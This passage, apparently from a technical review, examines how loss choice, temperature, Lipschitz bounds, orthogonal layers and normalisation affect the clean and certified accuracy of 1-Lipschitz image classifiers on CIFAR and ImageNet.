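Clean accuracy rises with every increase in temperature, though the last doubling adds only 0.7 points. The best temperature for certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, from 2 at 36/255 to 1 at 72/255 and 0.5 at 108/255. The default is below the best temperature for clean accuracy but above the best one for certified accuracy at 108/255.

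High temperatures also loosen the certificates. At τ = 8, the network withstood attacks of size 36/255 on 52.5% of images but was certified robust on only 30.8%. At τ = 0.25, the two figures were 39.5% and 37.0%. The benefit to clean accuracy depends on having enough data. With 2% of the training images, clean accuracy was 38.5% at τ = 1 and 37.8% at τ = 8.

In a separate experiment, Béthune and colleagues report that a constrained network with only 0.4 million parameters can reach 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its loss is properly adjusted. The network had eight convolutions and no residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. They trained it many times with cross-entropy, hinge and hKR losses, varying the temperature, the hinge margin or the weight of the hinge term. They adjusted the learning rate between 0.05 and 0.001 to suit these settings. Everything else stayed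 fixed, including the 300 training epochs, the data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and the pixel range of 0 to 256.

The 88.2% is the high-accuracy end of this search, so it shows what such a network can do when accuracy is the only goal. The experiment included no unconstrained network of the same shape, so the result doesn't show how much the constraint reduced accuracy. The 25-point difference from the best result in the table doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, because augmentation, architecture, learning rate and pixel scale also changed.

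### Hinge and hKR losses

The hinge loss, max(0, m − y·f(x)), has no temperature, but a small margin m has a similar effect to a high temperature. In the example of the cats and the dog, a hinge loss with m = 0.1 reaches zero with every animal classified correctly. With any m above 0.2, minimizing the loss gives the cats a score of −m and misclassifies the dog.

The hKR loss adds −y·f(x) to λ times the hinge term. With λ = 0, its minimizer is the Wasserstein classifier, and as λ grows, the loss behaves increasingly like the hinge loss alone. Raising λ trades margin for accuracy.

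There are several ways to extend hKR to many classes. The older version, which Serrurier and colleagues later replaced, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no problem. Write s for the score of the true class and rₖ for the scores of the wrong classes. The hinge part for one image is

max(0, m − s) + Σₖ max(0, m + rₖ).

For each class, the other part subtracts the average of that class's output over images of the class from its average over all other images.

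Serrurier and colleagues list three faults in this version. The relative weight of the true class falls as the number of classes grows. The averages come from one batch of images at a time, so the loss depends on the batch size. When there are many classes, a batch has few or no examples of some, which slows training. On ImageNet they used batches of 512 images for 1,000 classes, so about 600 classes would be missing from a typical batch.

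Their replacement gives each wrong class a softmax weight,

wₖ = exp(αrₖ) / Σⱼ exp(αrⱼ),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes only. The loss for one image becomes

−s + Σₖ wₖrₖ + λ[max(0, m − s) + Σₖ wₖ max(0, m + rₖ)].

The weights add up to 1, so the true class keeps its share of the loss however many classes there are. The parameter α is another temperature that multiplies the scores. A small α weights all wrong classes about equally, while a large one puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring wrong class. With α = 10, the value used for FashionMNIST, wrong-class scores of −0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 get weights of about 0.002, 0.007 and 0.991. Training can then concentrate on the class the network is most likely to confuse with the true one, which helps explain why this change raised FashionMNIST accuracy from 72.2% to 88.6%.

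Béthune and colleagues used a different multi-class version, which puts the margin M = s − max rₖ directly into the two-class formula:

−M + λ max(0, m − M).

The certificate depends on M, so this loss directly targets the certified radius. In the paper's experiments, it gave better robust accuracy than the one-against-all version, and training was faster.

### Offsets and annealing

Many current methods use cross-entropy with an offset m, which they subtract from the true class's score during training. Brau and colleagues trace the offset to Tsuzuku and colleagues and the added temperature to Prach and Lampert. In the notation above, the loss is

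t · log(1 + Σₖ exp((rₖ − s + m)/t)).

Here the temperature t divides the scores, so a large t corresponds to a small τ. The factor t in front keeps the gradients from growing as t shrinks. As t approaches zero, the loss approaches the hinge loss max(0, m − M).

A typical offset is m = √2·L·ε, the most that an input change of length ε can reduce the margin. Training then proceeds as if an attacker had already made the worst possible change. For a 1-Lipschitz network and ε = 36/255, the offset is 0.20. An image with a margin of 0.15 is correctly classified, but the loss is computed as if its margin were −0.05, so the image continues to affect the weights strongly until its margin passes 0.20.

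The offset sets the margin at which the loss begins to treat an image as safely classified, and the temperature t sets how gradually the push toward a larger margin weakens beyond that point. Brau and colleagues report that a larger t improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy further.

GloRo and EMMA build the radius into the loss in other ways. GloRo adds an "abstain" class whose score is the highest incorrect class's score plus √2·L·ε, so the true class scores highest only when the prediction is certified at radius ε. EMMA adjusts the offset for each image according to its current closest rival class, since requiring the full margin against every class is wasteful.

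Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, reduce the loss on images that already have a large margin. If p is the probability of the true class after the offset and temperature, their logit annealing loss is

−t(1 − p)^β · log p.

The factor (1 − p)^β in the annealing loss approaches 0 as p approaches 1. With β = 2, an image at p = 0.5 has about 165 times the loss of one at p = 0.9, compared with 6.6 times under ordinary cross-entropy. The annealing loss was designed as an alternative to an earlier method that rewards every increase in margin equally. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the earlier method and 0.284 with annealing.

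On ImageNet, switching to the annealed loss and changing nothing else raised clean accuracy from 47.3% to 47.8% and CRA at 108/255 from 16.9% to 18.7%. The results on CIFAR-10 were more mixed. For the smaller of two networks, clean accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.2%, but CRA at 108/255 fell from 42.7% to 40.7%, so the annealed loss mostly traded margin for accuracy there.

### Was the default temperature to blame for poor accuracy?

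Béthune and colleagues say that the default temperature is "partially responsible" for the poor accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks in earlier work, and that the set of functions such networks can represent is not the cause. The first claim is well supported for networks trained with plain cross-entropy. In their table, raising τ from 1 to 8 increased the clean accuracy of an otherwise identical network by 11.8 points. Chiron and colleagues later found a larger effect when they loosened the bound in a ResNet-18 experiment.

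But much of the earlier work did not use plain cross-entropy. Li and colleagues trained with a hinge loss, as did Trockman and Kolter, and Tsuzuku and colleagues used an offset, so a default temperature can't explain their results. The hinge margin may have lowered clean accuracy in the same way, but researchers who wanted certified accuracy accepted that deliberately. Lai and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network without extra training data has 68 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 81.6%, well below the 88.2% of the tiny network tuned by Béthune and colleagues. But it also has a CRA of 70.6% at 36/255, so the lower clean accuracy need not mean that the loss was badly chosen.

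Lai and colleagues put more of the blame on the constraint. They argue that 1-Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every training image a large margin, and support this with a lower bound on the training loss. The bound is too weak to settle the matter. It equals the network's true error rate minus terms that measure its flexibility, so it is informative only if flexibility is low. Their upper limit on flexibility is the Lipschitz constant L times the average length of an image, divided by the width of the margin. A 32-by-32 colour image with an average pixel value of 0.5 has a length of at least 27.7, so for L = 1 and a margin of 0.2 the limit is at least 138, even though the quantity it limits can never exceed 1.

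A geometric argument supports their conclusion better, because the distance between two images of different classes caps the sum of the images' certified radii. But this cap restricts only certified accuracy, since a network can still classify both images correctly with small margins.

A low temperature is mathematically equivalent to a tight constraint, so low accuracy can't be blamed on one rather than the other. An unconstrained network is insensitive to the default temperature because it can rescale its own scores, and the constraint removes that freedom. Raising τ restores it, but this shrinks the certified radii, as the last rows of the table show. An ill-suited loss explains a good part of the low clean accuracy in some earlier papers, but not the difficulty of being accurate and certifiably robust at once.

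### Choosing losses for a fair comparison

Training both networks with default cross-entropy makes the comparison uneven, because it fixes the effective temperature of only the constrained network. For the CIFAR-10 network in the table, this would widen the accuracy gap by almost 12 points compared with τ = 8. The effect of the default can also range from harmless to severe depending on whether pixel values go up to 1 or 256.

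Tuning the loss for the constrained network alone biases the comparison in its favor. Serrurier and colleagues trained their OTNNs with a loss that has three adjustable settings, and the unconstrained networks with plain cross-entropy. An unconstrained network has little to gain from a temperature, but other settings can limit how far its scores grow. Béthune and colleagues mention weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. A fair comparison would tune these as thoroughly as the constrained network's τ, m or λ.

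What a network is tuned for matters as much as how much it is tuned. The network in the table had its highest clean accuracy at τ = 8, but at that setting it certified only 2% of images at a radius of 108/255. An accuracy gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature, the pixel scale and the certified accuracy of the same trained network.

A single long training run can cover many points on the trade-off between accuracy and margin if the temperature τ changes slowly enough for the network to adapt, so each temperature doesn't need its own network. Béthune and colleagues changed τ gradually while training on FashionMNIST, and the balance between accuracy and margin shifted with it. One network started at τ = 1 and another at τ = 4, and both finished at τ = 2. Their validation accuracies were 77.5% and 77.2%, and they gave the same prediction on 93.5% of validation images.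 Networks that moved to high temperatures needed more epochs to settle.

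## The accuracy gap at different certified radii

The accuracy gap depends on how large a radius the constrained network has to certify, and for how many images. Chiron and colleagues report clean and certified accuracy for one architecture trained under a range of Lipschitz bounds, so their results show how the gap changes as the guarantee gets stronger.

### One architecture under different Lipschitz bounds

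The table adds certified accuracy and accuracy under attack to the clean accuracies from the ResNet-18 experiment on CIFAR-10, for the five bounds L that the paper tabulates. Because L and the temperature are interchangeable, the rows also describe 1-Lipschitz networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 128.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy gap | CRA at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
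|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 92.95% | – | No certificate | 0.28% |
| L = 128 | 88.55% | 4.4 | 0.77% | 32.76% |
| L = 32 | 86.73% | 6.2 | 30.83% | 41.93% |
| L = 16 | 85.49% | 7.5 | 47.20% | 46.14% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 14.8 | 62.12% | 51.80% |
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 29.8 | 55.89% | 47.45% |

The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attack programs. Its radius of 0.5 is about 3.5 times 36/255, so the last two columns are a lower and an upper bound on different quantities.

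A bound of 1 is the usual choice in this field, but here the network with L = 1 does worse than the one with L = 4 on all three measures. It loses 15 points of clean accuracy, 6 points of CRA at 36/255 and 4 points of accuracy under attack. Raising L from 1 to 4 therefore closes about half of the 30-point gap in clean accuracy without weakening the guarantee.

A tighter constraint can lower CRA because CRA counts only correct predictions. The L = 1 network certifies 89% of the images it classifies correctly and the L = 4 network only 80%, but the L = 4 network classifies many more images correctly. The order might change at a much larger radius. In the temperature experiment of Béthune and colleagues, the best temperature fell as the radius grew. But Chiron and colleagues tabulate CRA only at 36/255, and the L = 4 network is still ahead under attack at 0.5.

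Above L = 4, clean accuracy rises as certified accuracy falls, and the loss per point gained grows with L. Going from 4 to 16 adds 7.3 points of clean accuracy and removes 14.9 points of certified accuracy, or about two points lost for each point gained. Going from 16 to 32 adds only 1.2 points and removes 16.4, which is more than 13 lost per point gained. From 32 to 128, the loss is more than 16 points per point gained. Accepting 85% clean accuracy instead of 88% keeps certificates for almost half of the test images instead of fewer than one in a hundred.

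The certificates disappear because the margin they require grows with L, while widening the margin soon does little to reduce the cross-entropy loss. Certifying a radius of 36/255 takes a margin of about 0.20 × L, which is 0.8 for L = 4 and 25.6 for L = 128. If the true class leads nine tied rivals by exactly this margin, the loss on that image is 1.62 for L = 4, so training keeps increasing the margin. For L = 128, the loss would be about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, and training almost stops increasing the margin long before it gets that large.

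The L = 128 network loses 4.4 points of accuracy and has almost no certified robustness. Even so, about a third of the test images withstood the attack at 0.5, compared with 0.28% for the unconstrained network. The constraint therefore still affects what the network learns, and loosening it further would probably recover some more accuracy. The two doublings of L from 32 to 128 added 1.8 points in total.

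The rest of the 4.4 points could come from the substitute parts described earlier. The constrained network has the usual ResNet-18 widths of 64 to 512 channels, but the shortcuts that halve the image size also differ, moving the pixels of each two-by-two patch into separate channels before a small convolution. The constrained networks trained for far longer, so a shorter training run cannot explain the gap.

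The certified radii at loose Lipschitz bounds may also be smaller than they need to be. To reach a bound of 128, Chiron and colleagues describe multiplying the convolutions and the dense layer by 1.31 each, but they don't mention scaling the plain shortcuts that carry a block's input past its two convolutions. If those shortcuts keep a factor of 1, a block that weights the two paths equally can stretch distances by at most 1.36, not the 1.71 that the two convolutions allow. Five of the eight shortcuts are plain and the other three each contain one scaled convolution, so the whole network's bound would be about 27, not 128. All the certified radii at L = 128 would then be almost five times too small. Correcting them wouldn't change the network's clean accuracy, but its CRA could be well above 0.77%.

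### Robustness with and without a proof

Chiron and colleagues also trained the ordinary ResNet-18 by adversarial training, which attacks the training images and teaches the network to classify the altered versions correctly. This produces no certificate, because the network still has no useful Lipschitz bound, but it shows how much accuracy this architecture loses when it is trained only to be hard to fool.

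The adversarially trained network reached 86.99% clean accuracy and correctly classified 61.88% of the test images under the attack at 0.5. Adversarial training, which does not prove robustness, lowered clean accuracy by 6.0 points. A variant called CAAT, which trains against attacks on the network's confidence, lowered it by only 4.1 points and had 58.08% accuracy under attack.

No constrained network in the experiment does as well. The L = 32 network has nearly the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained network, at 86.73%, but its accuracy under attack is 20 points lower. CAAT and the L = 128 network differ by at most 0.3 points on clean images but by 25 points under attack. The L = 4 network's clean accuracy is 8.8 points lower than the adversarially trained network's, and its accuracy under attack is still 10 points lower.

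This roughly divides the L = 4 network's gap of 14.8 points. The ordinary architecture loses about 6 points in becoming robust, and the other 8.8 are lost in making robustness provable. The 8.8 points are probably an underestimate, because the adversarially trained network is also the more robust of the two, but they include any accuracy lost to the substitute parts and to a loss function not aimed at robustness. The fixed-bound networks were trained on unaltered images with plain cross-entropy, while the adversarially trained network was trained on the kind of change used in the test.

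The L = 4 network certifies 62% of the test images at a radius of 0.141, while the adversarially trained network withstands attacks on 62% of them at a radius of 0.5. For the same share of images, the certified radius is less than a third as large.

But a better attack could lower the adversarially trained network's 62%, while the L = 4 network's 62% is proved. Whether the proof is worth losing 8.8 points of accuracy and accepting a smaller radius depends on how much one trusts current attacks to find a network's failures.

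### How LiST chooses the bound

If the accuracy gap depends on L, we need a way to choose L. Chiron and colleagues propose Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), which chooses it by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence.

Tight constraints make a network underconfident, because the scores cannot get far enough apart to give any class a high probability. The L = 1 network classified 63% of the test images correctly, but its average confidence was only about 40%. The L = 128 network was overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 88.55%. Average confidence and accuracy should match at some value of L between 1 and 128.

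LiST looks for it during training. Chiron and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training images and, after every epoch, find the number T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on them when it divides all the scores. If T is above 1, the network is overconfident, and if T is below 1, it is underconfident. They then update the bound by the rule

new L = L / T.

With L = 20, for example, the bound loosens to 25 when T = 0.8 and tightens to 16 when T = 1.25. Early in training, the network's predictions have low confidence, so L rises quickly. They later become overconfident, and L falls. This phase of training ends when L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs, which takes about 2,200 epochs on CIFAR-10. The network then trains for another 100 epochs with the bound fixed and the held-out images added to the training data.

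On CIFAR-10 the bound settled at about 34.7. Four runs that started from bounds of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 ended within 3% of one another. Chiron and colleagues prove that such a bound exists if the trained network changes smoothly with L, but they don't prove that it is unique.

The bound that gives the best calibration can't be found more quickly by training a 1-Lipschitz network, finding the best T for it, and using 1/T. The 1-Lipschitz network was best calibrated when its finished scores were multiplied by 1.85, but networks trained under a fixed bound were best calibrated when that bound was around 32. Unlike rescaling the finished scores, loosening the bound during training lets the network learn a different and more accurate function, so higher confidence is justified.

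The LiST network had a clean accuracy of 86.59%, a gap of 6.4 points. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.8 points on average, compared with 4.7 for the unconstrained network. Chiron and colleagues call the result a "principled operating point" between accuracy and robustness. The rule for choosing L is principled with respect to calibration, but it does not depend on the radius to be certified. At 36/255, LiST certified 34.5% of the test images, while the network with the fixed bound of 4 certified 62.1%, so the rule is a poor way to choose L for certification at that radius.

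The 34.5% is uncertain. It is the average of three runs in the main comparison, but a second table gives a CRA of only 25.8% for a LiST network with a bound of 34.66, trained on the same 50,000 images. The network with a fixed bound of 32 had a CRA of 30.8%, and one would expect a slightly looser bound to give only a little less than that. The clean accuracies in the two tables differ by only 0.3 points.

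To make the network more robust, Chiron and colleagues keep the calibration rule and add an offset to the loss. An offset of 3 gave 76.93% clean accuracy, 63.06% CRA and 53.04% accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy was 1.2 points lower and CRA 0.9 points higher than with the plain L = 4 network. The offset kept the network calibrated but hardly improved the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

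The calibrated bound also depends on the amount of training data. LiST set a tighter bound when there were fewer images: 15.7 for 10,000 and 5.2 for 1,000. Cutting the training set from 50,000 images to 10,000 lowered clean accuracy from 86.9% to 77.4% but raised CRA from 25.8% to 37.6%. CRA was surely lower with 50,000 images because the rule loosened the bound, so the extra data improved clean accuracy instead of CRA.

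The calibrated networks certified few images on harder datasets. LiST reached 57.3% clean accuracy and 10.4% CRA on CIFAR-100, and 42.8% clean accuracy and 12.9% CRA on TinyImageNet. The table for these datasets contains only LiST networks, so it can't be used to measure the accuracy gap.

### Accurate and robust networks from one method

In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, Boissin, Mamalet, Fel and colleagues (2025) developed the type of orthogonal convolution that Chiron and colleagues later used. To demonstrate it, they trained two 1-Lipschitz networks on each of two datasets, one for accuracy and the other for certified robustness.

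| Dataset | Version | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accurate | 91.5% | 0% | 2.3 million |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 74.0% | 64.3% | 41.3 million |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust, with extra data | 85.3% | 75.0% | 46.3 million |
| ImageNet | Accurate | 68.2% | 0% | 53.1 million |
| ImageNet | Robust | 42.1% | 26.3% | 53.1 million |

The accurate networks were trained with a loss based on cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of the score vector, not its length. Halving all the scores leaves this loss unchanged, so minimizing it does not require large margins. In effect, this removes the limit on the scores, as an unlimited temperature would. The layers are still orthogonal and the network is still 1-Lipschitz, but no test image had the margin of 0.20 that a radius of 36/255 requires.

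Boissin and colleagues trained the robust networks using cross-entropy with a temperature and an offset of 2.12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this offset is more than ten times the margin needed to certify a radius of 36/255.

The 17.5-point difference between the first two CIFAR-10 networks can't be attributed to certification alone, because the networks differ in almost every other way too. The robust network has 18 times as many parameters and trained for 3,000 epochs, compared with 150 for the accurate one. It is a plain stack of convolutions modelled on the 2019 network of Li and colleagues, while the accurate one has 16 residual blocks with a much more efficient kind of convolution. These differences result partly from how Boissin and colleagues tune their networks. They start with no required margin and strengthen the data augmentation until the network no longer fits all its training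 images. Then they raise the margin, and enlarge the network and train it for longer until it fits the images again.

Fortunately, they also exchanged the two architectures, training each with the other's settings. This fills in the missing half of a two-by-two design:

| Architecture | Trained for accuracy | Trained for robustness | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small residual network | 91.5% clean, 0% CRA | 71% clean, 47% CRA | 20.5 points |
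| Large plain network | 85% clean, 0% CRA | 74% clean, 64.3% CRA | 11 points |

With the architecture held fixed, the same change of training lowers clean accuracy by 20.5 points in the small network and 11 in the large one, and the small network gets 17 points less CRA from it. The 17.5-point gap in the published pair also reflects a change of architecture, since it compares the best architecture for one purpose with the best for the other. That may be the right comparison for someone choosing a system, but 11 and 20.5 are better measures of how much accuracy a given network loses when a certificate is required. The loss depends on the architecture, so each architecture has a different accuracy-loss curve.

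The third CIFAR-10 network used extra training images and a recipe from other researchers, with the loss settings divided by ten. It beat the ordinary robust network by more than ten points on both measures. Part of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and certification may therefore come from a shortage of data, but confirming this would require separate evidence.

On ImageNet the pair is more closely matched, with the same number of stored parameters and the same basic blocks. But the robust version handles pooling and image borders differently, uses larger filters, and trained for 300 epochs instead of 90. It lost 26.1 points of clean accuracy and gained 26.3 points of CRA. On CIFAR-10, even the small residual network gained more than two points of CRA for each point of clean accuracy it lost. The ImageNet certificates also cover a smaller share of the correct predictions, 62% compared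 with 87% for the large CIFAR-10 network.

Boissin and colleagues describe the accurate networks as competitive with unconstrained ones of similar size, but their results table contains no unconstrained network. The nearest reference for CIFAR-10 is the ResNet-18 of Chiron and colleagues, which reaches 92.95%, only 1.5 points higher. The architectures and augmentation differ, so this isn't a matched comparison. It still suggests that orthogonal layers and GroupSort2 do not by themselves lower CIFAR-10 accuracy by four points, and that part of the 4.4-point gap at L = 128 comes from the remaining limit on the scores or from that particular architecture.

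On ImageNet, the 68.2% accuracy is close to that of Serrurier and colleagues' OTNNs, which probably also certified very little at 36/255. The drop to 42.1% better reflects how much accuracy this method lost to get a useful certificate.

### Networks with very loose bounds

Several other studies limited the Lipschitz constant with little or no loss of accuracy. Most of them were not aimed at certification, and their bounds are so loose that the results provide little evidence of how much accuracy a network loses when it is built to be certified. They still help show where the accuracy gap begins.

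In *Invertible Residual Networks*, Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) wanted a classifier that could also recover its input from its output. A residual block computes x + g(x), which is invertible if g has a Lipschitz constant below 1. To recover x from the output y, one starts with any guess and repeatedly replaces it with y − g(guess). Each step multiplies the error by at most g's Lipschitz constant, so the guesses converge to x. They therefore limited the spectral norm of each convolution in g to a value c below 1. Since g contains three convolutions, the whole block can still stretch distances by a factor of up to 1 + c³.

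Their comparison is unusually well matched because the unconstrained network has the same architecture and settings and lacks only the limit on the weights. Most accuracy gaps are harder to interpret because activation, pooling and loss also change. For 54 blocks, the product of the factors 1 + c³ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the residual part of the network, excluding any other layers.

| Limit c on each convolution | Bound for 54 blocks | Gap on CIFAR-10 | Gap on CIFAR-100 |
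|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 × 10¹² | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 5 × 10⁹ | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 8 × 10⁶ | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 4 × 10⁴ | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 580 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

With 10,000 test images, the gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 are too small to distinguish from chance, but the gaps of 2 and 5.5 points are not. So accuracy falls well before the bound is tight enough to certify anything. Even with a Lipschitz bound of 580, certifying a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 116. On CIFAR-100, accuracy falls earlier and faster as the bound tightens, consistent with the general pattern that constraints reduce accuracy more on harder problems.

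*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) used the constraint to prevent overfitting. After each training step, the method scaled down any layer whose norm exceeded a limit λ. On CIFAR-10, VGG19 reached 88.98% accuracy with a limit on the spectral norms and 88.39% without one. The limit was 4 per layer, so the Lipschitz constant of the 19-layer network could be as high as 4¹⁹, or about 3 × 10¹¹. With that constant, a margin of 10 would certify a radius below 10⁻¹⁰. The bound was not strict, because the method estimated each norm with a single step of power iteration, and a fuller calculation afterwards showed that some layers slightly exceeded the limit.

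In the 2021 version of *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, all the networks use batch normalisation, whose learned scale the method also limits, and each result is an average over five runs. The constrained VGG19 was again more accurate than the unconstrained one, by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 (92.57% against 90.43%) and 2.8 points on CIFAR-100. A wider residual network gained 0.2 and 1.1 points. These accuracy gaps are negative, and the gains for VGG19 are much larger than the variation between runs. However, Gouk and colleagues tuned the limits for the highest accuracy on validation images, which selects a loose limit whenever a tight one reduces accuracy.

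The 2018 experiments also show why comparing bounds across methods can mislead. With a limit of 2 per layer, the VGG19 network had a bound of 2¹⁹, or about 520,000, but the constraint was already too tight, and the network fitted the data less well than with the best limit. Chiron and colleagues' network reached 86.73% with a bound of only 32, because orthogonal layers with GroupSort2 can use more of the permitted slope than norm-limited layers with ReLU. A curve of accuracy loss against L therefore holds only for one way of building the network, while CRA can be compared across all of them.

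A more recent example, which covers ImageNet, is *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025). Its method adds a penalty to the training loss when a layer stretches its input too much. To save computation, it checks each layer only in a small number of random directions. The direction in which the layer stretches its input most may lie mostly outside these, so the bound is guaranteed only with high probability.

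Their ResNet-18 reached 63% accuracy on ImageNet, 21 points above the robust network of Boissin and colleagues, with a Lipschitz bound of about 65,500. But certifying a radius of 36/255 with this bound would require a margin of about 13,000. A margin of 20, which already means near-certainty under cross-entropy, certifies a radius of 0.0002, one-eighteenth the size of the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image.

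The same table lists two rival methods on the same architecture. GloRo reached 35.5% with a bound of about 196,000, and LipDiff, which tightens the bound by solving an eigenvalue problem, reached 66% with a bound of about 52,500. LipDiff has both the tightest bound and the highest accuracy, so the differences reflect how well each method trains rather than accuracy lost to a tighter bound. The advantage of ul Abdeen and colleagues' method over LipDiff is that it uses 5.4 gigabytes of memory instead of 117 and takes about a nineteenth of the time. They did not train an unconstrained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, so the accuracy gap for their 63% result is unknown.

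On MNIST they did include an unconstrained network, which reached 96.5% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 141. Their penalised network reached 97.8% with a bound of 10.3, even though it fitted the training data less closely. As with VGG19, the constraint seems to have reduced overfitting. However, 96.5% is low for MNIST, where the small convolutional networks of Gouk and colleagues exceeded 99% with or without a constraint. With that stronger baseline, constraining the network improves accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

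## How training difficulty and training time affect the gap

A constrained network can be less accurate than its unconstrained counterpart because training did not find good weights, even if they exist. Its gradients may be too small, and it has to train without batch normalisation. Each epoch also usually takes longer, so fewer epochs fit into a fixed number of hours. Better training methods could remove this part of the accuracy gap without weakening the guarantee.

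### How gradients shrink

Training changes a layer's weights according to the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The program computes these gradients backwards, starting from the scores. If J is the matrix of partial derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, the gradient at the input is

g_in = Jᵀ g_out.

The singular values of J are the factors by which the layer stretches small changes in different directions. In a 1-Lipschitz layer none of them exceeds 1, so g_in is never longer than g_out, as Li and colleagues explain. An unconstrained network can make up for a layer that shrinks gradients with another that enlarges them. No layer in a 1-Lipschitz network can enlarge the gradient, so if one layer shrinks it, it stays smaller for all the layers before that one.

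*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2023) reports a severe case of vanishing gradients in a network of "Sandwich" layers, which place an activation function between two weight matrices. The gradient's length fell from 0.18 at the final layer to 0.0000003 at the first convolution. There were five blocks of five convolutions between them, so the average loss was about 40% per convolution. Plain gradient descent hardly changes the early layers when gradients are this small. Optimisers such as Adam, which scale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, can partly compensate.

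ReLU shrinks gradients too, because its slope is zero for negative inputs. If half the units in each layer have negative inputs and the gradient is spread evenly over all the units, it loses 29% of its length at each layer and has about a thousandth of its original length after 20 layers.

Orthogonal layers avoid this. For a square orthogonal layer JJᵀ = I, so

‖Jᵀg‖² = gᵀJJᵀg = ‖g‖².

GroupSort2 only reorders its inputs, so it also preserves the gradient's length, and a stack of such layers passes the gradient back without shrinking it, however deep the stack is. The exception is a layer with more outputs than inputs, which preserves the length of signals going forward but not always that of the gradient going back. Changes to the layer's input can't move its output in every direction, and the gradient loses its components in the directions the output can't move.

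Preserving the full length isn't strictly necessary for training. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* describes convex potential layers (CPL), which are Murari and colleagues' residual blocks with τ at its maximum:

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

These layers are 1-Lipschitz but not orthogonal. When a unit is off, its term is zero and the gradient passes back unchanged through the x term. Meunier and colleagues trained networks of up to 1,000 such layers without normalisation or any limit on gradient size.

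### Difficulties specific to orthogonal layers

The set of orthogonal convolutions is split into disconnected pieces, which limits what training can reach. Li and colleagues proved that one-dimensional orthogonal convolutions with n channels and filters of length K form 2(K − 1)n + 2 pieces. With K = 1 there are two, the rotations and the reflections, and no gradual change turns a rotation into a reflection. For two-dimensional filters of size 2 by 2 there are at least 2(n + 1)² pieces, which is 8,450 with 64 channels. Gradient-based training moves continuously, so it stays in the piece where it started, even if better weights lie in another.

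Li and colleagues' remedy is to double the number of channels. A single piece of the larger set can then represent every convolution of their type with the original number of channels, but this takes four times as many parameters. A matched comparison fixes the widths, so it can't use this remedy. It isn't clear how much accuracy the constrained network loses as a result.

The way a program enforces the constraint also affects training. Li and colleagues show that taking an ordinary gradient step and then scaling the weights back down to a norm of 1 can fail to converge to the right solution. They got better results by building the scaling into the network's forward computation, so that the gradients account for it.

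### Why batch normalisation breaks the bound

Batch normalisation replaces each value x in a channel by

γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After training, μ and σ² are fixed averages, so the operation is a straight line with slope γ/√(σ² + ε). Gouk and colleagues give the layer's Lipschitz constant as the largest such slope over all channels (they leave out ε). With γ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the slope is about 100.

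*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the slope is large only when the variance is small. Prach and colleagues prove that the total variance of a batch of images cannot increase from one layer of a 1-Lipschitz network to the next, so small variances are to be expected there. If earlier layers have shrunk a channel's standard deviation to 0.1, batch normalisation with γ = 1 multiplies both the signal and the backpropagated gradient by ten. Ordinary networks benefit from this amplification, which a Lipschitz bound of 1 rules out.

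Batch normalisation can have a large Lipschitz constant only because it divides by the standard deviation. *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (2020) splits the operation into centring and rescaling, and shows that centring has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. During training, when the mean and variance depend on the batch, the bound for the whole operation is 2/√ε, where ε is the small constant added to the variance. This bound is about 630 for ε = 0.00001.

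Gouk and colleagues keep batch normalisation and limit γ. But *LOTOS* (2024) reports that Boroojeny and colleagues found that changing γ directly leads to poor training and test accuracy. A likely reason is that the limit is stricter than necessary. If a convolution shrinks everything by a factor of ten and the normalisation enlarges it by ten, the two together are 1-Lipschitz, but a separate limit on the normalisation rules this out. Boroojeny and colleagues control the two layers together, which works better in practice, but their method is only approximate.

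### Centring and 1-Lipschitz residual blocks

The usual substitute is centring alone, as in the Orthogonium library of Boissin and colleagues. Centring keeps the values near zero but does not restore a signal or gradient that has shrunk.

The library also has four residual blocks that combine a 1-Lipschitz function f with a shortcut:

- Apply f to half of the channels and leave the other half alone.
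- Compute αx + (1 − α)f(x), with α learned between 0 and 1.
- Compute (x + f(αx))/(1 + |α|), with any learned α.
- Compute √(½x² + ½f(x)²) for each entry, plus a small constant under the root for numerical stability.

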